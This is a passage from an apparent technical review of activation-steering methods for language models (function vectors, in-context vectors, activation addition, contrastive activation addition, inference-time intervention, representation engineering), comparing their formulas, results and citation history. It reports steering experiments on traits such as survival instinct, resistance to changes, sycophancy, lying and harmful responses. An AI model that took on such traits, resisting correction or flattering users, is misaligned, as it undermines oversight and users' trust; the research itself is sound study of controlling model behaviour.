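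Brumley and colleagues concluded that in-context vectors overfit to the format of their pairs. When they applied the vectors to ordinary sentences, function vectors lost accuracy but still beat the unsteered model on every functional task. In-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks and lost nearly all of it on others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem with style. Steering vectors for second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly from the setting where they were extracted to summaries and emails, while the effect of the vector for a tweet-like style became much stronger.

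### Too few heads, or the wrong layer and strength?

Brumley and colleagues suggest that a few attention heads carry functional tasks but not behaviours. A function vector collects the output of only 20 heads, so it would miss most of what makes a review positive. As evidence, they added up the causal indirect effects of the top 20 heads for each task. The total was high for capital cities, where function vectors work well, and low for detoxification, where they fail. Across the tasks, this total correlated strongly with the function vector's success.

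The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A function vector is the sum of those heads' outputs, so it would be unlikely to work if none of them had an effect. The causal indirect effect is also based on the probability of a single correct answer. France has only one capital, but a polite version of a sentence can begin in dozens of ways, and a head that made all of them slightly more likely would get a low score. The low total for detoxification may therefore be due as much to how the effect is measured as to the model.

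The comparison also changed several things at once, including how the vectors were computed, where they were added to the model and how strongly. Brumley and colleagues tried many strengths and numbers of pairs for in-context vectors and reported the best result for each task. They tested function vectors at a single strength and, in the main comparison, only at layer 11. These choices favour in-context vectors, so the function vectors' better results on functional tasks are secure for this model, but their worse results on behaviour are less secure.

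Todd and colleagues never proposed tuning the strength of function vectors, and when Brumley and colleagues tried it, the model produced incoherent text, so they left the strength untuned. Da Silva and colleagues later got many failing function vectors to work by searching over strengths, layers and numbers of heads, though only on functional tasks.

Brumley and colleagues varied the layer, and the results partly support the alternative explanation. Adding the function vector at one middle layer raised average performance on the behavioural tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two raised performance by up to 21.36%. Every change of layer made performance on functional tasks worse. The vectors therefore contain some information about behaviour that adding them at the standard layer does not reveal. A gain of this size still could not close a gap like the 71 points on sentiment.

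When function vectors were added at more than two layers, the text began to break down. This is not a fair test of function vectors at many layers, because each extra layer received the vector at full strength. A matched experiment would lower the strength as the number of layers rises, and also add in-context vectors at a single layer with a strength tuned for it.

Two other studies bear on the explanation, one for each method. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, applied the function vector recipe to a behaviour in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Their demonstrations paired unsafe questions with safe answers, and they multiplied the resulting vector by an adjustable strength. These are the shares of harmful responses on six sets of dangerous questions, without the second stage of their method:

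| Question set | No steering | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 19.9% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| HarmEval | 21.6% | 14.6% |

A vector from a few heads can evidently change behaviour. But refusing a request is unusually simple, because a first word such as "Sorry" largely settles the rest of the answer. How well function vectors work may depend more on whether the first word decides the outcome than on whether the task is functional or behavioural.

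Brumley and colleagues suspect that top-down methods do poorly on functional tasks because a single direction in the model's overall activity is unlikely to contain a precise mechanism. The vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* are evidence against this, since they work well on antonyms without any search for heads. Nadaf computed them from full sets of demonstrations instead of single pairs, and added them at the last token of a single layer after trying every layer and strengths from 0.5 to 5. Any of these differences might explain why they worked better than in-context vectors, but the top-down approach itself can't be the reason in-context vectors did poorly.

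### Later comparisons

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, ran both methods on newer models, with the settings from the original papers. The table gives average accuracy on 12 classification tasks:

| Model | Query alone | Demonstrations | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5% | 78.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 85.0% | 82.2% |
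| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 61.0% | 68.5% | 56.9% | 60.4% |

Neither method reliably replaces demonstrations, because function vectors can lower accuracy and in-context vectors can have little effect. In Llama, the function vector raised accuracy on sorting questions by type from 62.0% to 81.4%, but lowered it on choosing causes and effects from 94.0% to 82.5%. On three of the 12 tasks, the in-context vector left accuracy unchanged in all five runs. It was probably too weak, so these results may reflect the default strength more than the direction. In-context vectors also had little effect when the models wrote longer texts, such as translations and summaries. They moved Llama's average score from 42.9 to about 43, compared with about 55 for demonstrations.

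Woo and colleagues think the underlying problem is that a fixed vector cannot adapt to the query. Their method learns a function that predicts, from the current input, how demonstrations would change the output of each attention layer. In Llama, it averaged 80.7% accuracy. When they replaced the function with a fixed vector for each layer, equal to the average change, accuracy fell to 72.8%, slightly lower than without steering.

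Fixed vectors can work much better when they are trained. In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested the existing methods on questions about images, using IDEFICS 9B, a model that reads both pictures and text. On one of their two sets of questions, the model scored 29.3% with the query alone, 30.2% with a function vector, 34.8% with an in-context vector and 43.7% with a task vector. They then trained one vector per layer to reproduce the effect of 32 demonstrations and added these vectors at every token, much as in-context vectors are added. Accuracy rose to 58.5%, above the 56.2% the model reached with the demonstrations themselves.

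Some of that gain must come from the training data, which included the correct answers to 8,000 questions. Even so, a fixed vector at each layer was enough for a varied task. The weakness of in-context vectors on such tasks therefore seems to come more from computing the vector from activation differences, without checking its effect on the output, than from adding the same vector everywhere.

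## How activation addition and representation engineering resemble and differ from these methods

In-context vectors start from demonstrations but otherwise follow the procedure of behavioural steering. Researchers developed most of that procedure, in several versions, between June and December 2023. All of them subtract one set of activations from another, but they differ in what they subtract, which parts of the model they read activations from and where they add the result.

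### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues published activation addition in August 2023, two months before the first papers on task vectors and function vectors. The method needs only two prompts, one for the property the user wants and one for its opposite:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before layer l.
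3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a strength c and add it to the user's prompt at layer l, starting at the first token.

When steered with the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. When steered at the best layer with a second vector, "weddings" minus a blank, more than 90% of its completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

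Turner and colleagues tested whether the vector simply acts like an extra word in the prompt by comparing their effects on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The wedding vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, respectively. The word improved prediction of wedding sentences about as much as the vector did, but unlike the vector, it made other sentences harder to predict.

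Turner and colleagues report that adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate" works less well. In their single example completion, subtracting a blank instead of "Hate" left the text as insulting as before. This is weak evidence that steering needs an opposite, because they ran the example at layer 10 although they found layer 6 best for the "Love" vector, and the wedding vector worked without an opposite.

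Larger tests gave more modest results. When Llama 3 8B continued negative film reviews, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of positive continuations from 41.7% to 66.9% but made the text less fluent.

### Averaging over many examples

A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended property. "Love" and "Hate" are also different words with different typical contexts, and the vector contains all of these differences. Contrastive activation addition reduces the problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which matched the behaviour they wanted to change. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and computed

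v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(qᵢ, matching letter) − h(qᵢ, opposite letter)]

where h is the state at the answer letter and N is the number of questions. The two prompts in a pair differ only in that letter. If "A" and "B" match the behaviour equally often, the average cancels the letters themselves and keeps what the matching answers have in common.

They added the vector at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the matching answer on 50 new questions:

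| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In six of the seven behaviours Panickssery and colleagues tested, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), adding the vector slightly lowered the score. This was an easy test, because the new questions had the same two-option format as those used to build the vector. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers, and those ratings moved with the vector.

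Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are computed from whole responses instead of answer letters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure for sycophancy and hallucination. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), one encouraging the trait and the other asking only that the model be helpful. The researchers filter the responses, average the residual stream over all response tokens, and subtract the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same method for traits such as humour and optimism, and adds the vector at one layer with strengths from 0.5 to 2.5.

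Persona vectors and contrastive activation addition both use a difference between average activations, but persona vectors come from text the model wrote itself, which is closer to the text they are later used to change.

### Using a probe to choose attention heads

Like function vectors, inference-time intervention reads attention heads instead of the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues published the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023) as a way to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each.

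For every head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, while many others were no better than chance. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they took the direction θⱼ from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. While the model writes, the method changes the residual stream in each layer by

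h ← h + α Σⱼ Qⱼ(σⱼθⱼ)

where the sum runs over the chosen heads in that layer, σⱼ is the standard deviation of head j's output along θⱼ, and Qⱼ is the matrix that carries the head's output into the residual stream. Everything after α is fixed in advance, so the method adds one constant vector per layer. Each head's part enters at that head's own layer, the arrangement that Pham and colleagues later used for function vectors.

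The method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model that always declined to comment would otherwise get a perfect score. When the method used a small set of training questions, LLaMA 7B itself scored 43.5% with it, compared with 30.5% without it, 49.5% with demonstrations in the prompt instead, and 51.4% with both.

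Li and colleagues also compared several directions in LLaMA 7B, choosing the best strength for each:

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Direction the probe uses to separate true from false | 34.8% |
| Difference between the averages | 42.3% |

The probe was therefore more useful for choosing heads than for setting the direction. The direction that best separates two groups of activations is not necessarily the one that moves the model from one group to the other.

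Inference-time intervention and function vectors both use a small set of attention heads, but they select them differently. Li and colleagues chose heads for inference-time intervention by what information a classifier could extract from them, while Todd and colleagues chose heads for function vectors by how much their outputs changed the model's answer. These criteria can yield different heads, as they did in Opiełka and colleagues' work on word relations, because a head may contain information that later layers never use.

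Choosing heads by probe did help, since shifting all the heads scored only 35.4%. But Li and colleagues did not try choosing them by causal effect, so their results do not show that the model normally relies on these heads for truthfulness. They also moved each head's output by 15 or 20 standard deviations, far outside its usual range. A shift that large could change the answers even through heads that normally have little influence.

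### Reading directions

Representation engineering also starts from information a classifier can extract, but it uses the whole hidden state. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) divides the field into reading, which finds a direction for a concept, and control, which changes the model along that direction.

To find a direction for truthfulness, representation engineering inserts statements into a template that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and records the model's state at the last token. For behaviours such as lying, it instead prompts the model to act as an honest or a dishonest person and records the state at each token of the response. It then pairs the states, subtracts one state in each pair from the other, and takes the first principal direction of the differences as the reading vector v. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

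The calculation resembles the one for in-context vectors, but Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference for behaviours. This keeps a standard PCA routine from missing the shared direction. In the earlier example with the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), reversing the second gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1), whose average is (0, 1). The routine subtracts this average, which leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and returns (1, 0), the shared direction.

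A reading vector v can be useful without being added to the model's activations. Its dot product with a hidden state h, v · h, scores how strongly that state expresses the concept. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy was 31.0% when its own probabilities determined the answer. When Zou and colleagues instead chose the answer with the highest truthfulness score, accuracy rose to between 55.0% and 58.9%, depending on the examples used to compute the vector.

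Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that is good for reading may not be good for control. For control they also propose contrast vectors, which are computed for each input by running the model on it under two opposing prompts. Contrast vectors worked much better than reading vectors, but they require extra runs of the model every time. Woo and colleagues later observed that a fixed vector also did worse than an input-dependent one for in-context learning.

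### One formula for the additive methods

Apart from contrast vectors, all these methods add a vector that the researcher has computed in advance:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the strength, and the researcher also chooses the layers and tokens at which to apply the formula. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes contrastive activation addition this way and uses separate symbols for the position where the researcher reads the activations and the position where they add the vector. These positions often differ; for example, Panickssery and colleagues read the activations at the answer letter but add the vector at every token after the prompt.

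Function vectors fit the formula with α = 1. Activation addition uses a different v for each token position, while inference-time intervention and in-context vectors use a different v for each layer. In-context vectors also require rescaling the state to its original norm.

Zou and colleagues describe two other operations, and both fit if α may depend on the current state. One strengthens whatever is already there by setting α to 1 or −1, according to the sign of h · v. The other removes the concept by setting

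α = −(h · v) / ‖v‖²

which leaves the state with no component along v.

| Method | Data | Subtracted | Read from | Where the vector enters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | One prompt with demonstrations | Nothing | State at the last token | One layer, last token, replacing the state | Right answer without demonstrations |
| Function vector | Many prompts with demonstrations | Nothing | Heads with the largest causal effect | One layer, last token | Right answer without demonstrations |
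| In-context vector | Pairs of texts | Unwanted text | States after all layers, last token | All layers, all tokens | Change in style or safety; accuracy on some tasks |
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | Opposite or blank prompt | State at each token, one layer | One layer, first tokens | Change in topic, sentiment or toxicity |
| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of two-option questions | Opposite answer | State at the answer letter | One layer, all tokens after the prompt | More or less of a behaviour |
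| Inference-time intervention | True and false answers | False answers | Heads with the most accurate probes | Layers of the chosen heads, each new token | Answers both true and informative |
| Reading vector | Pairs of texts or responses | Other member of the pair | State at the last token or each response token | Chosen layers, if at all | Detecting or changing a concept |
| Persona vector | The model's own responses | Responses without the trait | Average state over the response | One layer, throughout generation | More or less of a trait |

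The task vector is the only one in the table that does not fit the formula. Hendel and colleagues overwrite h with their vector θ, which is the same as adding θ − h. Because θ − h changes with every query, no fixed v can reproduce it.

However, adding a very strong vector comes close to overwriting the original state. Each layer rescales the state before using it, so a long vector dominates the sum. Turner and colleagues added "Anger" minus "Calm" at a strength that made it nearly ten times as long as the original states, and estimated that about 90% of the result came from the vector. The prompt still affects the output because the vector is added only at the first few tokens, and the later ones keep their own states. In their experiments, adding a vector at the last token reliably broke the syntax. Function vectors are also added at the last token, but their length is set by the ordinary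 head outputs they sum, and most tests require only a one-word answer.

### Why subtraction matters

Task vectors and function vectors don't involve subtraction, but every behavioural method in the table does. To see what subtraction achieves, suppose states have only two coordinates and all share an offset of (10, 0), whatever the text. The task direction is (0, 1), and states from prompts with demonstrations average (10, 2).

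The cosine between this average and the task direction is

2 / √(10² + 2²) ≈ 0.20

so the raw average points mostly along the offset. Subtracting the offset leaves (0, 2), and the cosine becomes 1.

Now take a bare query with the state (10, 0). Adding the raw average gives (20, 2), where the task coordinate is a tenth of the offset. In a real prompt with demonstrations it is a fifth, and because each layer rescales the state, the ratio matters more than the size. Raising the strength doesn't solve the problem. At strength α the ratio is

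2α / (10 + 10α)

which stays below a fifth however large α becomes. Adding the centred vector (0, 2) gives (10, 2), exactly the state of a real prompt, and a larger α can make the task signal stronger still.

Overwriting needs no subtraction. Replacing (10, 0) with (10, 2) gives the right result, and the new vector has to include the offset because the old one is overwritten. This may partly explain why Hendel and colleagues got good results with a whole hidden state, while Todd and colleagues got poor ones when they added an average of such states to a bare query. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer, so the offset may not explain the entire difference.

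### Mean-centring

Real activations do have such an offset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, found a substantial one in GPT-J's residual stream and a much smaller one in Llama 2. They describe each activation from a set of target texts as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + nᵢ

where f is the direction the texts share, b is the offset and nᵢ is noise. Averaging removes most of the noise but leaves b. They therefore subtract the average activation on general text, which approximates b.

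Methods that subtract opposites remove the offset b without estimating it. If the wanted text has the activation α₁f + b and the unwanted text has α₂f + b, their difference is (α₁ − α₂)f. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that activation addition and representation engineering may work partly for this reason. Estimating the offset separately makes it possible to steer toward a property with no obvious opposite, such as the fantasy genre.

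They tested this by steering stories between genres. In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed the same words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", for the uncentred fantasy, science fiction and sports vectors. After centring, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. When GPT-2 Small was steered with a centred vector, it continued stories with more words from the new genre and fewer from the original.

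For toxicity, they made a vector from affectionate paragraphs and added it while GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments. The centred vector reduced toxicity more than the uncentred one and more than the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Some of the steered text is mostly repeated declarations of love, which a toxicity classifier would rate as non-toxic. The result for a centred vector made from ordinary non-toxic comments is more useful, because that vector lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive.

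The third test used the six word tasks from Todd and colleagues' main experiments. Jorgensen and colleagues centred the simpler baseline, the average state of a whole layer over prompts with demonstrations, rather than the function vector itself. At layer 15 of GPT-J, centring raised average zero-shot accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from the capital cities and English-to-French translation tasks. Centring did not help at every layer.

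The 45.7% is not directly comparable with the 57.5% that Todd and colleagues reported for function vectors in the same model, because the two figures come from different layers. Todd and colleagues used layer 9 for both the function vector and the layer average, and the layer average scored 9.5% there. The uncentred average scored 29.2% at layer 15, so most of the improvement from 9.5% to 45.7% could come from the change of layer rather than from centring. Layer 15 was also among the best layers for the centred average, whereas Todd and colleagues had fixed their layer in advance.

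The two studies may also have used different queries. Todd and colleagues kept only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with demonstrations. Jorgensen and colleagues followed the same evaluation method but do not say whether they applied this filter. The filter made little difference in Todd and colleagues' tests, so it probably matters less than the layer. A fair comparison would use the same queries for both vectors and each vector's best layer.

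Centring the function vector would also help. In the GPT-2 models, Jorgensen and colleagues found a smaller offset in the attention outputs than in the residual stream. If GPT-J is similar, the function vector, as a sum of head outputs, contains less of the offset even before centring, which could explain some of its advantage over the layer average.

All prompts with demonstrations share a format and call for a short answer. Centring with general text leaves these features in the vector because ordinary text lacks them, so some of the gain could come from a general signal to give a short answer. Subtracting the average over prompts for *other* tasks would remove that signal and show how much of the gain is specific to the task.

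### Settings and differences in kind

Many of the differences in the table are settings. A researcher could add a function vector at several layers, or a persona vector at the last token only, without changing the vector. Choosing between an average difference and a principal direction usually matters little too. But settings can determine whether a method works, as the results at layers 9 and 15 suggest.

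The choice of what to subtract in the formula changes what the vector represents. Subtracting general text removes only the offset. Subtracting an opposite also removes everything the two texts have in common, such as their topic and format, and gives the negative direction a meaning. Panickssery and colleagues could subtract their vector to make Llama 2 less willing to accept changes. Subtracting the vector for capital cities has no comparable meaning, because naming capitals has no opposite.

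Unlike adding, overwriting discards the old state and has no strength to adjust. It is therefore better suited to testing whether a state is sufficient for a task than to making a reply slightly more cheerful.

The methods also choose heads differently, which affects what a successful result is evidence for. When Todd and colleagues' vector works, it supports a claim about which heads carry the task in a normal run. Successful inference-time intervention shows that pushing the model in a certain direction makes its answers more truthful. That is all its users need, but the heads that normally produce truthful answers could be different from the ones the method changes.

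## Which papers cited and built on which, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can end up with the same formula because one group learned it from another or because several groups reached it separately. Most of the founding papers came out so close together that borrowing between their first versions was unlikely. The main exception is more than a year older: Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, added vectors to the hidden states of GPT-2 and called them steering vectors. The methods appeared in this order:

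- May 2022: steering vectors found by optimisation
- June 2023: inference-time intervention
- August 2023: activation addition
- October 2023: representation engineering, task vectors and function vectors
- November 2023: in-context vectors
- December 2023: contrastive activation addition

Six of these eight methods date from the last five months of 2023, but some of the ideas had circulated earlier. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) mention in *Activation Addition*, the original title of their activation engineering paper, that they had already used the method to change the goal of a simple agent in a grid world. Zou and colleagues describe that paper as the culmination of a series of blog posts, so other steering researchers could have known the method before August.

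### Steering vectors found by optimisation

Subramani and colleagues asked whether a model with frozen weights already contains what it needs to write any given sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights and 12 layers. For each target sentence x, they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

This is the log probability of the sentence with z added to the model's hidden states. The model then generated text from only a beginning-of-sentence token, with z added.

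They tried this on 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They measured success with BLEU, which scores the overlap between the output and the target from 0 to 100:

| Where z enters | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, all positions | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, all positions | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, first position only | 99.8 |
| Just before the output layer, all positions | 6.7 |

The vectors worked best in the middle layers of the model, as task vectors later did. For 64 of the sentences, the average of eight vectors, each found from a different random start, still reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. But each of these vectors stores a single sentence, whereas a task vector has to work for new queries.

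Their experiment on sentiment is much closer to the later methods. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(z for wanted style) − mean(z for unwanted style)

The method changed the sentiment of a new sentence by adding λv to that sentence's own vector. With λ = 1, "the taste is excellent!" came out unchanged, and with λ = 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant." At λ = 1.5 the model repeated itself, so choosing a strength was a problem from the start. The method did about as well as a model trained for the task on labelled data, though clearly worse than the best systems, and it remained competitive with only ten examples of each sentiment.

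Contrastive activation addition uses the same difference of averages, but it averages recorded activations, so it doesn't need to search for a vector. Turner and colleagues had already removed the search by replacing gradient descent with two ordinary runs of the model, which they present as their advance. They credit Subramani and colleagues, and a 2023 paper by Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas, with pioneering activation engineering. Optimisation returned in 2024, when Peng and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce the effect of 32 demonstrations.

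### What the founding papers cite

Revised versions are more informative than first versions here, since nobody can cite a paper that hasn't appeared yet. The table gives the version for each paper:

| Paper | Version | Steering work cited | Task, function or in-context vectors cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | October 2023 | None | None |
| Todd and colleagues | October 2023 | None in the section on related work | None in the section on related work |
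| Todd and colleagues | February 2024 | Seven works, in one sentence | Task vectors |
| Panickssery and colleagues | July 2024 | Subramani and colleagues, activation addition, inference-time intervention, representation engineering | In-context vectors |
| Turner and colleagues | October 2024 | Subramani and colleagues, inference-time intervention, representation engineering | In-context vectors |
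| Zou and colleagues | March 2025 | Activation addition, inference-time intervention and several blog posts | None in the introduction or the section on related work |

Hendel and colleagues cite 21 works, of which the closest to steering is a paper on soft prompts, trained vectors placed in front of the user's text. They note that soft prompts and task vectors both push the model towards a task, but that the model computes a task vector itself as it reads the demonstrations.

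In a revision made between October 2023 and February 2024, Todd and colleagues added their sentence on steering and acknowledged task vectors as concurrent work. Their main experiments use none of the seven steering methods as a baseline.

Two of the three steering papers in the table cite in-context vectors, but neither cites task vectors or function vectors. Panickssery and colleagues list in-context vectors under "activation engineering", next to activation addition and representation engineering. They say that, unlike their own method, in-context vectors act at every layer and change attention activations rather than the residual stream. The claim about attention activations doesn't match a later account by the inventors' group, which uses the state after each layer. Turner and colleagues place in-context vectors among the methods that followed theirs, but elsewhere in the same version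 of their paper they call them contemporaneous. Either description is defensible, since the two papers are three months apart.

By the middle of 2024, then, some steering researchers were treating in-context vectors as one of their own methods, as the procedure would suggest.

### How much an omission tells us

Some omissions in the table matter less than others. Zou and colleagues cite nothing later than 2023 in their related work section, even in the March 2025 version. They probably never updated the section. If so, it means very little that they leave out function vectors, which appeared in the same month as their own paper.

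Panickssery and colleagues cited work from October and November 2023, including in-context vectors, so they could also have cited Hendel's paper on task vectors and Todd's on function vectors. Turner and colleagues had a whole year to cite those two papers. They updated their references to include in-context vectors and representation engineering, but still left out task vectors and function vectors.

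They may have known about function vectors and not cited them. The same reference list also leaves out contrastive activation addition, the direct successor of their own method, even though Alexander Turner is one of the six authors of that paper.

The first version of the function vector paper, by Todd and colleagues, is a similar case. Its last author, David Bau, had already written a paper on a model of the board game Othello with four of the five people who wrote the inference-time intervention paper. Bau and his co-author Arnab Sen Sharma had also worked with Evan Hernandez on how language models represent relations between words and facts. Yet Todd and colleagues at first cited neither the inference-time intervention paper nor the paper by Hernandez, Li and Andreas that Turner and colleagues regard as pioneering. The February 2024 reference list includes both. The two groups probably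 had much closer social ties than their first reference lists suggest.

Many of the omissions more likely arose because the researchers saw themselves as working on different subjects. Panickssery and colleagues tried using demonstrations to change behaviour, but in early experiments these worked less well than system prompts. They therefore dropped demonstrations and compared contrastive activation addition with system prompts. After that, they had little reason to discuss how models learn from examples.

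Zou and colleagues contrast representation engineering with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its individual components and the connections between them. They list the work on induction heads, which studies in-context learning, as an example of mechanistic interpretability. They doubt that such explanations can ever be complete, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. Todd and colleagues say they build on the work on induction heads, and they search for important heads one at a time. By Zou and colleagues' classification, the function vector therefore comes from mechanistic interpretability, even though it is a single vector that anyone can add to the residual stream.

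An automatic citation count that matched author names without checking titles would introduce errors. "Liu et al., 2023" refers to the in-context vectors paper in Panickssery and colleagues' paper, but to a survey of prompting methods in Hendel and colleagues', so the count would show a link between task vectors and in-context vectors that doesn't exist. Panickssery's earlier posts on steering appear under the surname Rimsky in Zou and colleagues' references, so the count might treat one researcher as two.

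### Sources in common

Two groups can also come to resemble each other by reading the same earlier work. The best example is a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and others on locating and editing facts in GPT models. All four of the groups that published between August and October 2023 drew on it or referred to it, but they used it for different things:

- Hendel and colleagues took the data for their factual tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from it.
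- Todd and colleagues took from it part of their method for measuring the causal effect of a component.
- Turner and colleagues compared its editing method with one of their own vectors, which made GPT-2 XL write about Rome when asked about the Eiffel Tower.
- Zou and colleagues cited it among work on editing facts, and also moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, which they call the canonical task.

Hendel and colleagues took the name "task vector" from the task arithmetic of Ilharco and colleagues. Turner and colleagues classified the weight differences in task arithmetic as steering vectors that act on weights instead of activations, and treated the success of their own method as separate evidence that models build complex representations out of simpler ones. Todd and colleagues contrasted task arithmetic with their own work, because it creates a representation of a task by training, while they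 wanted to know whether the model already had one.

By 2023, researchers in both lines of work knew that editing a model's weights could change a specific fact it recalled, and that adding a vector to the weights could change its behavior. With that shared background, it is less surprising that several groups tried adding vectors to the activations within a few months of each other. The resemblance between function vectors and steering vectors therefore isn't evidence that either line copied the other.

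Acknowledgements are even weaker evidence. Todd and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety for computing resources, and Andy Zou and several of his co-authors on *Representation Engineering* worked there. This shows that the centre supported both projects, but an organisation can provide computing resources without discussing the research. The first version of the function vector paper includes the same acknowledgement, yet its related work section doesn't mention representation engineering.

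### From citing to using

Using another group's tasks or methods is better evidence of influence than citing its papers, because the borrowed material affects the results. Such borrowing had begun by the end of 2023, when Jorgensen and colleagues tested mean-centring, a steering technique, on the six word tasks from the function vector paper. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues applied the function vector method to harmful requests, and Brumley and colleagues tested function vectors and in-context vectors on the same tasks.

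By 2025 some researchers no longer treated the difference as important. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors as two steering methods, and a year later Woo and colleagues used function vectors and in-context vectors as baselines for the same problem, how to replace demonstrations.

Other papers continued to draw the boundary more narrowly. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* keeps Zou and colleagues' division of the field into reading and control, and lists mechanistic interpretability as a separate approach. It describes representation engineering as a search for high-level concepts, in which researchers give the network contrasting pairs of inputs and look for differences across a large population of neurons. An in-context vector fits this description almost exactly, but a function vector doesn't fit it well, because Todd and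 colleagues start from individual heads and don't subtract anything from the final vector.

In-context vectors became part of the steering literature within months, through both citations and procedure. Function vectors and task vectors entered it later, mostly through experiments by researchers who had invented neither method. The 2024 and 2025 revisions of the founding steering papers did not incorporate them.

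### What "function vector" came to mean

The methods' names became less reliable as the methods spread, but "function" already had two meanings in October 2023. Todd and colleagues used it for a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as turning a word into its opposite. Zou and colleagues used it for processes a model carries out, such as lying or seeking power, which they distinguished from concepts such as truthfulness. They extracted directions for both functions and concepts.

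Todd and colleagues' own term then changed in stages, as later researchers altered one or more parts of its definition:

| Researchers | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2025) | Used written instructions instead of demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Took the heads' outputs from a single prompt, without averaging over prompts |
| Pham and colleagues (2026) | Used written instructions, chose heads by relevance instead of causal effect, and added each output at its own layer |
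| Nadaf (2026) | Used the whole state, without choosing heads, and subtracted the average over zero-shot prompts |

In the first three cases, the vector still consists of the outputs of selected attention heads. Nadaf's vectors follow the formula of contrastive activation addition. They resemble Todd and colleagues' vectors only in coming from demonstrations and being tested on the same kind of task.

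This makes it risky to combine results from papers that use the name. Nadaf's success with antonyms doesn't support the claim that a few heads carry the task, because the method doesn't depend on particular heads. Similarly, some of the failures that Da Silva and colleagues found came from choosing too few heads, which can't happen with Nadaf's method.

The change of name also indicates a link between function-vector and steering research that can be missing from reference lists. Someone who sorted papers by keyword would file Nadaf's result under function vectors and miss that its method came from steering.

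## Attempts to explain prompting and steering with one theory

A shared theory would have to predict the effect of putting examples in a prompt and adding a steering vector in the same run. The most developed attempt is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, November 2025, revised March 2026). They propose that both interventions change how strongly the model believes in a concept, such as a personality it might adopt. Examples add evidence for the concept, while steering shifts the prior, the belief the model starts with.

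### Evidence and priors

Let c be the concept, for example "answer as a narcissist would", and c′ its absence. After the model reads a prompt x, the odds of c are

o = p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)

Bayes' rule splits the logarithm of the odds into two parts:

log o = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first part is the prior, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. When log o is zero, c and c′ are equally likely. As log o increases, the probability of c rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve.

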